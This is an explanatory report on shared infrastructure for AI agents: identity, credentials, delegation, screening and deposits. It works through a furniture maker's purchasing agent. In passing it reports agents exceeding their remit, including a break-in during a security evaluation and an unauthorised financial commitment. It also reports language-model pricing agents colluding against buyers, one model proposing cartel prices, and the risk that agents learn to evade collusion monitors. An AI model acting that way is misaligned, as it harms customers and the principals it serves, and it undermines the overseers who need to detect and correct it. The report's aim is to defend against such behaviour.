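# Shared infrastructure that helps responsible AI agents coordinate and restricts bad actors

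## What agent infrastructure is and whom it is meant to help or stop

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools, websites or other agents. Most current agents have a large language model at their core, with software around it that turns the model's text into actions, such as web searches, emails or payments, and feeds the results back. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, treats this loop as the defining feature of an agent. The system plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. A chatbot gives advice for its user to act on. Ordinary software does act, but only by following steps a programmer specified, whereas an agent can work from an instruction as loose as "find us a cheaper supplier".

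An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The agent's operator is the party that deploys and runs it, which may be the principal or a company that sells agents as a service. The counterparty is the person, website or other agent it interacts with. When the counterparty is a stranger's agent, both sides need a shared way to identify each other, exchange messages, make agreements and deal with breaches. Agent infrastructure is the set of systems that provide this.

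For example, a garden furniture manufacturer's purchasing agent might need 4,000 steel brackets after the usual supplier has run out. It finds an offer at a good price from a company the manufacturer has never dealt with. That company's sales agent answers its enquiry and asks for a deposit of 3,000 euros before production starts. The purchasing agent must decide whether to pay.

This is somewhat ahead of common practice. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that as of mid-2026 most companies either kept their agents in-house or limited outward-facing ones to narrow tasks such as answering customer queries. Few had deliberately set agents to coordinate with one another. In the trade press, PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) suggests faster adoption, describing agents that already negotiate supplier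 contracts and close deals. The deposit is at risk however fast such trade grows, because AI-written emails that impersonate suppliers are already the AI-enabled fraud tactic that companies meet most often, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *AI Fights Back*.

### Why a well-trained agent is not enough

Much safety research focuses on the agent itself. Developers train it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and resist manipulation. Even if this training succeeds with the purchasing agent, that agent still has no information about the sales agent, and the manufacturer cannot control how someone else trained or configured it.

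Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, gave two more reasons for caution in an interview with Filan, *Alan Chan on Agent Infrastructure*. Developers under competitive pressure may not adopt the available safety measures, and measures that work in training may fail in new situations. Chan called work on the agent itself useful and probably necessary, and he did not claim that outside systems are more reliable. He argued for an extra layer that can stop an agent when work on the agent has failed.

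Another difficulty would remain even if every developer did everything right. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that safety is not compositional, meaning that a system of agents can be unsafe even if each agent in it is safe. The proof constructs two agents that are safe on every input when each runs alone, but unsafe as a pair. Two simple pricing rules illustrate how this can happen. Suppose one seller's agent always charges 10% more than its rival, and the rival's agent always charges 1% less than the first. Either rule gives a sensible result against a fixed price, but together they multiply the price by 1.10 × 0.99 = 1.089 in every round, so after ten rounds it has more than doubled.

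In principle, one could examine the two agents together, since a system of agents is formally just a bigger agent. A company that runs both could do this, but the furniture maker and the bracket supplier cannot because neither has access to the other's agent. For this reason, Reid and colleagues conclude that some failures are beyond any single organisation's controls. *Worse Together* (2026) offers experimental support, finding that giving each user a separate agent can by itself create coordination problems and worsen the result for the group. One remedy is a lead agent that directs the others, but systems that form without a common designer may not have one.

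### The definition and the three functions

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agent infrastructure as "technical systems and shared protocols external to agents" that mediate and influence how agents interact with their environments and what effects they have there. Such infrastructure changes an agent's surroundings, whereas fine-tuning a model, rewriting its instructions or filtering its training data changes the agent itself. The paper compares this with road safety, which countries improve both by training drivers and by adding traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras. The definition excludes the memory systems and cloud computing that an agent needs merely to run.

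Infrastructure can influence agents because they do most of their good or harm through other parties. Web browsers, for example, warn users away from sites without HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between browser and site. These warnings put pressure on site owners whom the browser makers do not control. A certification system could similarly warn agents against dealing with counterparties that lack certain safeguards. An agent that nobody will deal with can do less damage, whoever trained it.

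Chan and colleagues sort the possible mechanisms by three functions:

| Function | What it does | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Links actions, properties and other information to particular agents, users or other parties | Identity binding (ties an agent or its actions to a person or organisation); certification (makes, checks and withdraws claims about an agent); agent IDs (identify one running copy of an agent and point to its credentials) |
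| Interaction | Shapes how agents deal with counterparties | Agent channels (keep agent traffic apart from other traffic); oversight layers (let a person or a monitoring system block or correct an action); communication protocols; commitment devices (enforce promises) |
| Response | Detects and remedies harm | Incident reporting; rollbacks (void or undo an action) |

In the brackets example, attribution would let the purchasing agent identify which company is responsible for the sales agent. An interaction mechanism such as escrow would hold the 3,000 euros with a third party until the goods arrive. Response would cover reporting a fraud and reversing the payment. These categories overlap. Reputation systems, for example, have no row of their own. They rely on attribution to establish whose record a counterparty is reading, and they influence interaction by steering business towards agents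 with good records.

The mechanisms also differ in how soon they become useful. An agent ID is of little use until other parties recognise it, and a communication protocol needs at least two users, but an oversight layer helps even the first company that installs it. Chan and colleagues take no position on what to build first, though they suggest that actors with few resources could start with tools that do not need wide adoption.

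### Four kinds of bad actor

The purchasing agent could lose the deposit in several ways, and some involve no criminal, even though the phrase "bad actor" suggests one. The choice of mechanism depends on where the harm starts.

The first case is a malicious principal. The sales agent does exactly what its principal wants, but the principal is a fraudster who has no brackets to sell. Training agents better only partly helps, because a fraudster whose agent refuses can look for another that complies. Mechanisms that reach the person behind the agent are more promising, such as a link to a legal identity, a record of past conduct that is hard to rebuild if abandoned, or a deposit that the fraudster cannot touch before delivery.

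A careless operator means no harm and may be easy to identify. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), a study of coding agents that control robots, includes in its threat model the related case of a user who has a legitimate goal but doesn't realise that an instruction will cause damage in the current circumstances. Știrile ProTV's *IA merge la cumpărături în locul nostru* relays a New York Times report of an American entrepreneur who asked an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated and accepted a commitment of 24,000 Swiss francs that he had not authorised. Knowing the entrepreneur's name would not have prevented this, but a spending limit enforced outside the agent, or a rule requiring human approval for large commitments, probably would have.

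An agent can be hijacked even when its principal and operator are honest and careful. The usual method is prompt injection, in which an attacker without direct access to the agent plants instructions in something it reads, such as a web page or a supplier's message, and the agent follows them. Wagner and Mushahwar, in *Who Said 'Buy'?*, consider a company whose purchasing agent has its instructions altered before a payment goes out, and ask who can then show what the company approved. Identity checks are weak protection here because the hijacked agent can pass them with its genuine credentials. Narrow permissions, monitoring, quick revocation and reliable records help more. The furniture maker has to worry both that the sales agent may be under an attacker's control and that its messages may be an attempt to take over the purchasing agent.

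Finally, an agent may pursue aims that nobody gave it. *Owner-Harm* (2026) distinguishes this from hijacking by whether an outside adversary manipulated the agent or the agent was itself the immediate cause of the harm. *Worse Together* cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, given a security task in an evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Punishment has little effect on such an agent because, as Reid and colleagues point out, agent identities are transient, and dismissal or liability does not deter an agent as it might an employee. Holding the operator liable can still encourage closer supervision, and counterparties can protect themselves by refusing to deal.

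Chan made a similar point in the interview with Filan, who had divided road infrastructure into clear markings, physical obstacles and licence plates. Chan said that clear markings, which for agents would be a plain statement of the rules, help only agents that tend to obey rules or respond to incentives. Identification, the equivalent of a licence plate, works even against bad agents because others can use it to turn them away.

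Some cases fall between the four kinds. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a purchasing agent told to find the lowest price. The agent could agree with other buyers' agents to cap what they pay suppliers. They would then have formed a buyers' cartel, even though the agent was pursuing its principal's own aim and nobody had hijacked it. Whether the principal counts as malicious or careless depends on what it knew. Agents can use channels and binding promises to run a cartel as easily as to complete an honest sale.

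### Signatures and credentials

Most of these mechanisms rest on two techniques from cryptography, both much older than AI agents.

A digital signature shows who signed a message and that nobody has changed it since. The signer generates two linked keys, which are in effect very large numbers. The private key stays secret, and anyone may have the public key. To sign the bracket offer, the sales agent's software computes a hash of the text, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character does. It then uses the private key to produce a signature that fits this fingerprint. The purchasing agent computes the fingerprint of the offer it received and uses the public key to test it against the signature. The test fails if someone has altered the price or the bank account on the way. Fingerprints are also useful on their own. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*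 (2026), a nuclear case study, describes how they make later tampering with an agent's output detectable.

The signature doesn't show whose key it is. A fraudster can quickly generate a key pair and call it "Reliable Brackets Ltd". A credential addresses this through an issuer, such as a business register or a bank, which checks the company and then signs a statement that a given public key belongs to that company's sales agent. The purchasing agent verifies the statement with the issuer's public key, which it must already have from a source it trusts. Websites already work this way. A certificate authority confirms that a site's key belongs to the owner of the domain name, and browsers come with a list of authorities they accept.

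But a credential is only a file, and anyone who has seen it can copy it. The purchasing agent therefore sends a fresh random number and asks the sales agent to sign it, which only the holder of the matching private key can do. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for dealings between agents, each agent has an identity card that covers its developer, code, operator and the context in which it runs. A registry signs the card, and two agents send each other such challenges before they cooperate. Other designs focus on linking an agent to a responsible party. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, describes credentials that bind an agent to its human or organisational owner and leave an auditable trail back to a person.

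These checks establish little about how an agent behaves. A valid credential means the issuer once vouched for certain facts and the agent now holds the right key. The issuer may have been careless, a thief may have copied the key, and a hijacked agent will still produce valid signatures. Issuers therefore also need a way to revoke a credential before it expires, and counterparties need to check whether it has been revoked.

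### What the purchasing agent has to find out

How much help the purchasing agent can expect depends on whether one company runs all the agents involved, several companies share a set of rules, or strangers meet on the open internet, as they do here. The sales agent has doubts of its own, since a buyer can cancel or fail to pay the balance. Before the 3,000 euros leave the account, the purchasing agent needs answers to six questions:

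1. Who is this? Some person or company should be answerable for the sales agent, and the manufacturer should be able to reach them if the brackets never come.
2. What can it prove? The supplier may claim that a human reviews large orders or that its agent keeps customers' data confidential, and the purchasing agent needs evidence from someone other than the supplier.
3. How do we connect? The two agents must find each other, use a common protocol and be sure that no impostor sits between them.
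4. What may it do? This concerns the sales agent's authority to make a binding offer as well as the purchasing agent's own limits, such as the largest deposit it can pay without asking a human.
5. How has it behaved? Earlier customers may have received their goods on time, or there may be no earlier customers.
6. What if it breaks its word? Escrow, a penalty or an arbitrator can make the deposit a reasonable risk even when the other answers are incomplete.

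## When a shared system helps responsible actors more than bad ones

Bad actors who want to work together, such as the members of a cartel, have to answer much the same six questions as responsible actors before they can rely on each other. A mechanism can therefore work as its designers intended and still help bad actors more than responsible ones. Which group benefits more depends largely on who can join, what membership is worth to them and what they lose if they commit a breach.

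### The case for defence-favoured tools

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (April 2026) argues for building such tools despite this risk. Forethought is a research nonprofit that studies how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. The essay covers AI systems that negotiate, settle disputes, monitor agreements and introduce people with shared interests, a somewhat wider subject than agent infrastructure. It is part of Forethought's 2026 series *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, on tools that could help people reason and coordinate while AI advances faster than their foresight.

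Better coordination could bring large gains. People miss many mutually beneficial trades because finding, negotiating and policing them is too difficult or expensive. Forethought expects easier coordination to raise productivity, help countries avoid wars, let large groups resist exploitation by small ones and make governments more accountable. It also thinks better coordination may be close to necessary for a safe transition to more powerful AI. A developer under competitive pressure has little reason to slow down alone, but might slow down if it could count on its rivals to do the same.

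Forethought names three harms these systems could cause. AI companies could collude against the rest of society, a small group could plot a coup, and the social habits that now hold agreements together could gradually erode. A supplier who delivers on time because it cares what its neighbours think will probably behave decently in other matters too. Escrow gets the goods delivered even if the supplier doesn't care, so people in a society that relies on it everywhere may come to care less what others think. Forethought worries most about confidential tools and sees no easy solution. If a matchmaking system exposes what people privately want, companies and states can use it for surveillance, but if it hides everything, criminals can use it to find each other.

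Forethought also describes three ways these tools could shift power. First, some actors may get them earlier, or get better versions. Second, actors who now face particular barriers to coordinating may gain more than those who already coordinate well. This could be good, since small cliques with clear interests already find each other fairly easily, which is partly how cartels form, while large scattered groups do not. But a criminal network that cannot trust its own members also faces a barrier, so it could gain too. Third, individuals and small groups could gain power relative to organisations, ideologies and nation states. Forethought doesn't claim to know whether these shifts would be good overall, because that depends on who ought to hold power as well as on how events unfold.

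It gives three reasons for going ahead anyway. The benefits are very large and include better coordination against misuse. Others will build the technology in any case, probably with less thought for the risks. And some applications look good under almost any assumptions, such as open facilitation of group decisions, or software that checks a constitution or voting rule for ways to abuse it.

Some evidence supports the claim that others will build it. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, published by the British public research funder ARIA, a researcher calls negotiation between agents "surprisingly feasible" after a few years of progress. ARIA's *Scaling Trust programme thesis* promises prize funds of several million pounds and funding for research on secure coordination between agents. But if the tools are coming anyway, that is a better argument for influencing their design than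 for speeding up the work, because earlier arrival brings their benefits forward only a little and leaves less time to build safeguards. The examples of safe applications are also conditional. Forethought notes that software for finding weaknesses in governance rules could help someone capture a company or stage a coup unless access is widespread.

Forethought says it does not know which designs are best and has not seen a convincing analysis from anyone else. "Defence-favoured" is therefore a goal for designers, and calling a system defence-favoured does not show that it favours defence.

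### An older version of the argument

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda that preceded today's agents, offered three arguments for the similar hypothesis that large, widely shared gains in the ability to cooperate tend to make people better off on balance.

The first argument is that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a side effect. If nearly everyone becomes better at cooperating, the direct benefits should often outweigh the side effects. The second is that although coercion draws on many of the same skills as cooperation, the gains tend to cancel out when both sides get better at threats, as when two chess players both train, whereas gains in cooperation add up. The third is that larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have done better historically than smaller parasitic ones.

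All of this depends on the gains being widely shared. Gains in the ability to coerce cancel out only if the victim gets them too, and the furniture maker won't defraud the bracket supplier in return. The historical argument is even weaker, because a structure can outcompete its rivals without treating people well.

The agenda's question about which tools favour cooperation over coercion is more useful to a designer. The agenda tentatively suggests trusted mediators, reputation systems, hardware that can verify observations, and plain messages, which a recipient can ignore if acting on them wouldn't benefit it. It also suggests that contracts may be safer than one-sided commitments. An extortionist can commit to a threat without the victim's consent, but a contract needs the consent of everyone it binds.

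But consent protects only the parties to the contract, so a tool that guards against coercion can still be very useful for collusion. The members of a cartel all consent to its terms, but the customers who pay the higher price have no say. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* lists the reputation systems of dark-web markets among its examples of harmful cooperation.

### Whether misaligned AI systems gain as well

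Some readers of Forethought's essay objected that its examples of misuse all involve human wrongdoers. A misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its principal did not set, could also use these tools to find allies and make bargains. One reader worried especially about a capable misaligned system working with weaker, obedient ones that companies have already connected to each other. This would be a danger even if AI systems coordinated no better among themselves than with humans.

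The reply in that discussion was that many of these tools could run on models not much stronger than today's, which are probably too weak to scheme effectively. Operators could also run older, cheaper models in parallel and investigate any disagreement. This makes it less likely that a mediator or monitor is itself scheming, but it is a weaker answer to the reader's worry, since old and obedient models are the ones a more capable system would try to fool.

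*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that superintelligent systems could predict each other so well that they reach whole bargains without negotiating. Similarly, two criminals who know each other well enough can give the police the same alibi without having agreed on one, because each can guess what the other will choose. The paper argues that humans could not take part in these bargains because humans and such systems cannot predict each other. This is speculative, but if it is right, the most dangerous alliances need no shared infrastructure, and withholding it would mainly handicap humans.

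German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms that could not communicate with each other. Reid and colleagues cite a finding that margins then rose by roughly 36% in local markets with two or three competitors. Economists call this tacit collusion, in which each seller learns from its competitors' prices that undercutting them is unprofitable.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested when language models collude. Two sellers, each run by a copy of the same DeepSeek model, repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. Each seller saw its own results and its rival's past prices but could send no messages, and was instructed to value future profits. Over ten runs, their prices settled at an average of $1.80, compared with a competitive price of $1.47 and a monopoly price of about $1.92. Their written reasoning often mentioned avoiding a price war.

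The researchers then changed one condition at a time:

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two alike, both valuing future profits | 22% |
| Two, one of which cannot see the other's past prices | 7% |
| Two, one of which cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
| Two, one running a smaller model | 21% |
| Three alike | 36% |
| Four alike | 11% |
| Five alike | 3% |

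With five sellers, no stable collusion emerged within 1,000 rounds. It also did not emerge when a language model faced an older kind of algorithm that learns by trial and error. A difference in model size did little to prevent collusion, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

A shared system can change several of these conditions at once. If it gives every seller a feed of rivals' prices, it gives them information they need to collude. If it helps a buyer find a fourth and fifth supplier, it makes collusion harder. A standard that leads everyone to run the same kind of agent would probably make collusion easier. Knowing that a system makes coordination easier is therefore not enough to tell whether it helps colluding agents.

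Keppo and colleagues' market is simple, and *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) considers the objection that such results are artefacts of simplified experiments and may not carry over to markets with many firms or fast-changing conditions. It replies that real markets also have features that make collusion easier, such as predictable seasons and a stable set of competitors. Collusion has also appeared in a richer simulation, a business test that Andon Labs reported on in February 2026. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to rival agents on its own initiative and later noted that the plan had worked.

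Those agents could talk to each other, which helped them collude but also left evidence. Reid and colleagues consider open collusion the easiest kind to detect, provided someone monitors the channel. They warn against training agents to avoid triggering the monitor, since this could teach the agents to collude in less visible ways. So a monitored shared channel is better than a private one, though it doesn't help against agents that collude only by watching each other's prices.

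Cooperation between AI systems could also help defend against misaligned or power-seeking ones. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) expresses the hope that cooperative systems would jointly restrain them, and suggests reputation systems for agents as one thing to build. Nobody has shown that this would work at scale. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which introduced a test of how well language models cooperate, acknowledged that it was unclear how to build cooperative abilities without enabling collusion against human overseers. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) still found no systematic understanding of how to adapt measures against human cartels to AI systems.

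The objection therefore counts seriously against speeding up coordination tools in general, but much less against a particular system that brings in more competitors, keeps rivals' price data separate and lets an overseer read the messages.

### Mistakes at the door

Any system that keeps bad actors out will also turn away some responsible ones. Suppose 1,000 operators apply to join a marketplace for agents, and 50 of them are bad actors. The marketplace admits 90% of the responsible applicants and 10% of the bad ones. These numbers and those in the rest of this section are illustrative.

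| | Everyone gets in | 10% of bad actors get in | 40% of bad actors get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible members | 950 | 855 | 855 |
| Bad members | 50 | 5 | 20 |
| Bad actors as a share of members | 5% | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| Responsible applicants among those excluded | 0 | 95 of 140 | 95 of 125 |

The screening looks excellent to a buyer inside the marketplace, because it lowers the chance that a randomly chosen member is a bad actor from one in 20 to about one in 170. But most of the applicants it excludes are responsible, even though the test is right nine times out of ten about each group. Responsible applicants outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1, so wrongly rejecting a tenth of them excludes more applicants than correctly rejecting nine-tenths of the bad ones. Counterparties would therefore be wrong to treat exclusion as proof of bad intent.

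The screening keeps out 45 bad actors, but it also loses the marketplace 95 responsible members, so it is worthwhile if one bad member does more harm than about two responsible members do good. That is probably true of a marketplace for bank transfers, but it may not be true of one for restaurant bookings.

If 40% of the bad actors get in, the marketplace still loses the same 95 responsible members but keeps out only 30 bad ones. Screening is then worthwhile only if a bad member does more than three times as much harm as a responsible member does good. A test that admits a bad actor only 10% of the time can still reach that 40% rate if rejected applicants can return under new names, because five independent attempts give a bad actor a 41% chance of getting in.

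Giving rejected applicants a second chance can be worthwhile. If each could try once more with the same odds, the number of responsible operators excluded would fall from 95 to about 10, while the number of bad members would rise from 5 to about 10. But in practice the second result will often repeat the first. A new company that fails because it has no trading history will fail again next week for the same reason, so a human review that looks at different evidence is likely to do more good than another run of the same test.

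Screening that misses some cheats can also do more harm than no screening if buyers trust it too much and check less carefully themselves. Suppose a cheat makes $100 in an open market, where buyers check everyone carefully, but $500 in a screened marketplace, where they don't. Fifty cheats in the open market would take $5,000 in total. Ignoring what excluded cheats do elsewhere, the total would fall to $2,500 if the screening let in five cheats, but rise to $10,000 if it let in 20.

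### Requirements that only responsible actors will meet

Besides screening actors to try to identify the bad ones, a shared system can set a requirement that only responsible actors will choose to meet. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) developed the theory for employers, who cannot see in advance how productive an applicant will be. Employers can learn about applicants from a qualification that teaches nothing useful, as long as productive people can get it more easily than others. If it were equally hard for everyone, everyone or no one would get it, and employers would learn nothing from it.

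The same reasoning applies to a marketplace. Call the value of membership to a responsible actor v and its cost of meeting the requirement c. For a bad actor, call them V and C. Each joins if membership is worth more than it costs, so the requirement separates the groups when

c < v and C > V.

If membership is worth the same to both groups, the condition becomes c < v < C, meaning that the requirement must cost responsible actors less than membership is worth and bad actors more. An audit of past accounts might meet this condition. A real supplier already has the accounts, whereas a shell company would have to forge them, along with supporting invoices and bank records. The advantage lasts only while forgery stays expensive, and AI tools are likely to make it cheaper.

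Fraud causes a further problem because it can make membership worth more to bad actors. Subtracting one inequality from the other gives

C − c > V − v,

so the difference in cost must exceed the difference in value. Suppose membership is worth $100 to an honest supplier, who makes a normal profit on a few extra orders, and $500 to a cheat who pockets the deposits. A flat fee costs both the same, so the left side is zero, and no fee can separate them. Below $100, both join. Between $100 and $500, the honest supplier leaves and the cheat stays, which is worse than having no fee. Above $500, the marketplace is empty. Certificates that are easy to get can likewise attract the wrong applicants.

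### A deposit that costs cheats more

A forfeitable deposit avoids this problem because its cost depends on what the member does after joining. *Signalling (economics)*, an encyclopedia article, counts possible penalties as part of a signal's cost, along with the expense of acquiring it. An honest member and a cheat can deposit the same sum but face very different expected losses.

Suppose the marketplace catches 40% of cheats and keeps their deposits. It also wrongly takes the deposits of 1% of honest members. Having the money tied up costs every member 2% of the deposit. Each cheat gains $500 and keeps it even if caught.

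For a deposit of size D, the cheat expects to lose 0.4D through forfeiture and 0.02D in financing. Cheating becomes unprofitable when 0.42D is more than the $500 gain, which requires a deposit of about $1,190. At $1,200, the cheat expects to lose $480 + $24 = $504, slightly more than the gain, so it stays away. The honest supplier pays $24 in financing and expects to lose $12 through wrongful forfeiture. It still joins, because the $36 total is well below the $100 that membership is worth to it.

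The deposit costs the cheat 42% of its value and the honest member 3%, a ratio of 14 to 1. A deposit of the right size can therefore deter the cheat without deterring the honest member, even if membership is worth nearly 14 times as much to the cheat. A flat fee costs both the same, so it can't do this when membership is worth more to the cheat.

Most of this advantage comes from detection. If the chance of being caught falls to 10%, the deposit has to rise to about $4,170 to deter the same cheat. The honest supplier then leaves, because a deposit that size costs it about $125, more than membership is worth. Below a detection rate of about 13%, no deposit can deter this cheat without driving out the honest supplier. If wrongful forfeits rise from 1% to 5%, the $1,200 deposit costs an honest member $84 instead of $36. A marketplace that wants to rely on deposits should probably invest in detecting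 fraud and judging disputes fairly before it raises the amount.

The calculation leaves out several things that could reverse its result.

**Harm outside the system.** A marketplace member forfeits its deposit if it wrongs another member. Members of a cartel keep their promises to each other and harm buyers who may not belong to the marketplace, so they forfeit nothing. They could also use deposits to punish a member who cuts prices. A rule against harming outsiders would help only if someone could detect the harm and had the power to take the deposit.

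The same deposit may have to cover several frauds. If a cheat takes money from three buyers before the first one complains, the gain is $1,500. With a separate 40% chance of being caught each time, the chance of being caught at least once is 78% and the expected loss is about $965, so a deposit that deterred one fraud would not deter all three. A patient cheat could also trade honestly for a year, then cheat on a much larger order. But repeated trade can also discourage fraud, because a member who expects years of profitable trade would lose those profits as well as the deposit if expelled.

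In the model, a bad actor wants money and compares $500 with $504. A state-backed group that wants to sabotage a supply chain may treat $1,200 as a minor expense. A deposit large enough to deter such a group would drive out nearly everyone else, so the marketplace needs other protection, such as tight limits on what any new member can do.

A deposit can keep out honest companies that face high borrowing costs. A small company that has to borrow at 8% instead of 2% pays $96 to finance the same deposit and expects to lose another $12. At a total cost of $108, it stays out, though it is as honest as the members who joined. A rich cheat may find it easier to raise the money than a poor but reliable supplier does.

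Some of these companies may still be able to sell to buyers who check quality themselves. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) extends Spence's model to employers who have some direct but imperfect information about applicants. In this model, some good workers skip the costly signal because better-informed employers hire them without it. Likewise, a furniture maker with an experienced purchasing department could test a sample of brackets and buy from a supplier that cannot afford the deposit. Buyers without that expertise would still have to rely on the deposit.

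## Linking an agent to someone who answers for it

A deposit protects against even an unknown cheat, but only up to the amount deposited. Recovering a larger loss, or stopping a cheat from returning under a new name, requires knowing which person or company is behind the agent. Nobody can sue or fine the agent, because AI agents have no legal standing.

Chan and colleagues divide identity binding into two steps: authenticating a person or organisation, and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. Several parties can share responsibility. If an employee's agent causes harm, the manager who reviewed its actions and their employer may also have to answer for it. The link need not be public, since a counterparty may only need to know that it exists and that a court could trace it.

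### From the company to a single message

Suppose the bracket supplier is a real company, and its sales agent offers the 4,000 brackets for 6,000 euros, with half due in advance. An identity system could let the purchasing agent trace that offer to the company. The details that follow are illustrative.

The supplier first obtains a credential from a business register or bank, which checks that the company exists and that the applicant is authorized to sign for it. If the issuer accepts forged papers, all the later signatures in the chain will still be valid, but they will lead to a company that does not exist.

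The supplier then gives the sales agent its own identifier and key pair, which belong to one instance, meaning one running copy with its own memory, tools and history. The supplier may run 50 copies of the same software, and if an attacker takes over one, the other 49 should be able to carry on. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes short-lived identities tied to claims that others can check, such as a signature over the agent's current code and model. Rechecking these claims at every critical operation would expose an agent whose code has changed since it started.

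Next, the supplier signs a delegation, a statement of what this instance may do in the company's name and until when. The sales agent later starts a sub-agent to arrange delivery and signs a narrower delegation for it. The chain now has three links:

| Document | Who signs it | What it establishes | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company credential | Business register | This key belongs to the supplier | In one year |
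| Delegation to the sales agent | Supplier | May sell brackets for at least 1.40 euros each, accept orders up to 10,000 euros and request deposits into one named bank account | Friday, 18:00 |
| Delegation to the sub-agent | Sales agent | May agree a delivery date for this order | Today, 18:00 |

*AI Identity* describes the rule that holds such a chain together, called scope attenuation. Each delegation may narrow the permissions it passes on but never widen them. If S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ are the sets of actions that successive delegations permit, and t₁, t₂, …, tₙ are their expiry times, the last agent may do at most

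S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ, until the earliest of t₁, t₂, …, tₙ.

If the sales agent tried to let its sub-agent name a different bank account, the permission would be void, because the sales agent never had that power itself.

When a message arrives, the purchasing agent's software works back along the chain. It checks that the business register is a trusted issuer, that each signature matches the right key, that each scope lies within the one before, and that no link has expired or been revoked. It also has the sender sign a fresh random number. Finally, it checks that the message is within the sender's powers. If an attacker hijacks the delivery sub-agent and uses it to announce that the supplier has changed banks, the signature will be genuine, but the software will reject the new account number because this sub-agent may only agree delivery dates. The sales agent runs the same checks on the purchasing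 agent to find out whether it may commit the furniture maker to 6,000 euros.

Both companies log the order together with the chain of delegations, and they should keep the log where the agents cannot change it. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security firm recommends relying on the log of the system that receives an action and treating the agent's own account only as a claim. He also wants companies to keep logs longer, because Anthropic took 72 days to notice a fabricated tip that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police. Logging every action under someone's name is probably impractical. Chan and colleagues doubt that anyone could link individual mouse clicks to an identity, and ask whether groups of actions would be a better unit. For the bracket purchase, one record each for the offer, the order and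 the payment would probably be enough.

If the supplier discovers the hijacking, it revokes the sales agent's delegation. This also ends the sub-agent's powers, which derive from that delegation. But revocation protects only counterparties that learn of it, and the rest depend on the expiry date. A thief who steals a 30-day credential at a random moment can use it for 15 days on average, compared with 30 minutes for a one-hour credential. But the issuer must constantly renew very short-lived credentials, and if its systems fail, every honest agent soon has to stop. A company might therefore rely on expiry for small purchases and check for revocation before any large payment. Neither precaution recovers a deposit that the purchasing agent has already paid.

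### Why a borrowed password destroys accountability

Many companies skip most of these steps. A purchasing manager can give the agent her password for the payment system, and the agent logs in as her. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online identity, calls this equivalent to giving another person your password, but says it has become normal in the rush to deploy agents.

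If 3,000 euros then go to a fraudster, the log shows that the manager's account made the payment. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* explains that such a log cannot show whether the employee initiated an action, the agent acted on her behalf, or the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task. The manager therefore cannot prove that the agent made the payment, even if it did, and she could also take the money herself and blame the agent.

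Long-lived API keys cause a similar problem. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends to a service to gain access. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that such a key doesn't prove who is using it, usually gives broad access, and often lies unprotected in configuration files and logs. If three agents and a contractor share one key, the service can't tell them apart, and cancelling the key to stop one of them cuts off all four.

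Agents are also bad at keeping secrets. SC Media's *Phishing the agent* reports on tests by Okta, which sells identity management. Researchers asked one agent to fill in a form for a fictitious business, and it entered its entire store of email addresses, passwords and keys into a visible field. Another agent handed over a token, a digital pass to a service, and only afterwards warned that the token should be cancelled. Okta has a commercial interest in the subject, but its remedy of never giving agents the secrets would prevent such leaks however common they are.

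*AI Identity* cites figures suggesting that most organisations have not followed this advice: 21.9% treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. The rest let agents inherit people's credentials.

Asking a human to approve more steps may not restore accountability. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" by reflex, so a recorded approval no longer shows that anyone considered the action. The furniture maker would do better to ask its manager once about the deposit than forty times about web searches.

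### What existing standards can and cannot do

Engineers could build much of the bracket chain from existing parts, each of which solves a different piece of the problem.

OAuth lets a user give a program limited access to a service without revealing a password. The manager logs in to her accounting service directly and approves the agent's request, for example to read invoices. The service issues a token for that request, and the agent presents the token whenever it needs the data. The Rich Authorization Requests extension can make the permission more specific, for instance by limiting it to one payment. Another extension, Demonstrating Proof of Possession, ties the token to a private key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from attackers.

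This works well when one user gives one agent access to one service. *AI Identity* finds that OAuth does not handle longer chains of delegation. Chan and colleagues add that a token is specific to one service, so it cannot show that an agent dealing with one customer is the same agent that cheated another, or that a sub-agent belongs to the agent that created it.

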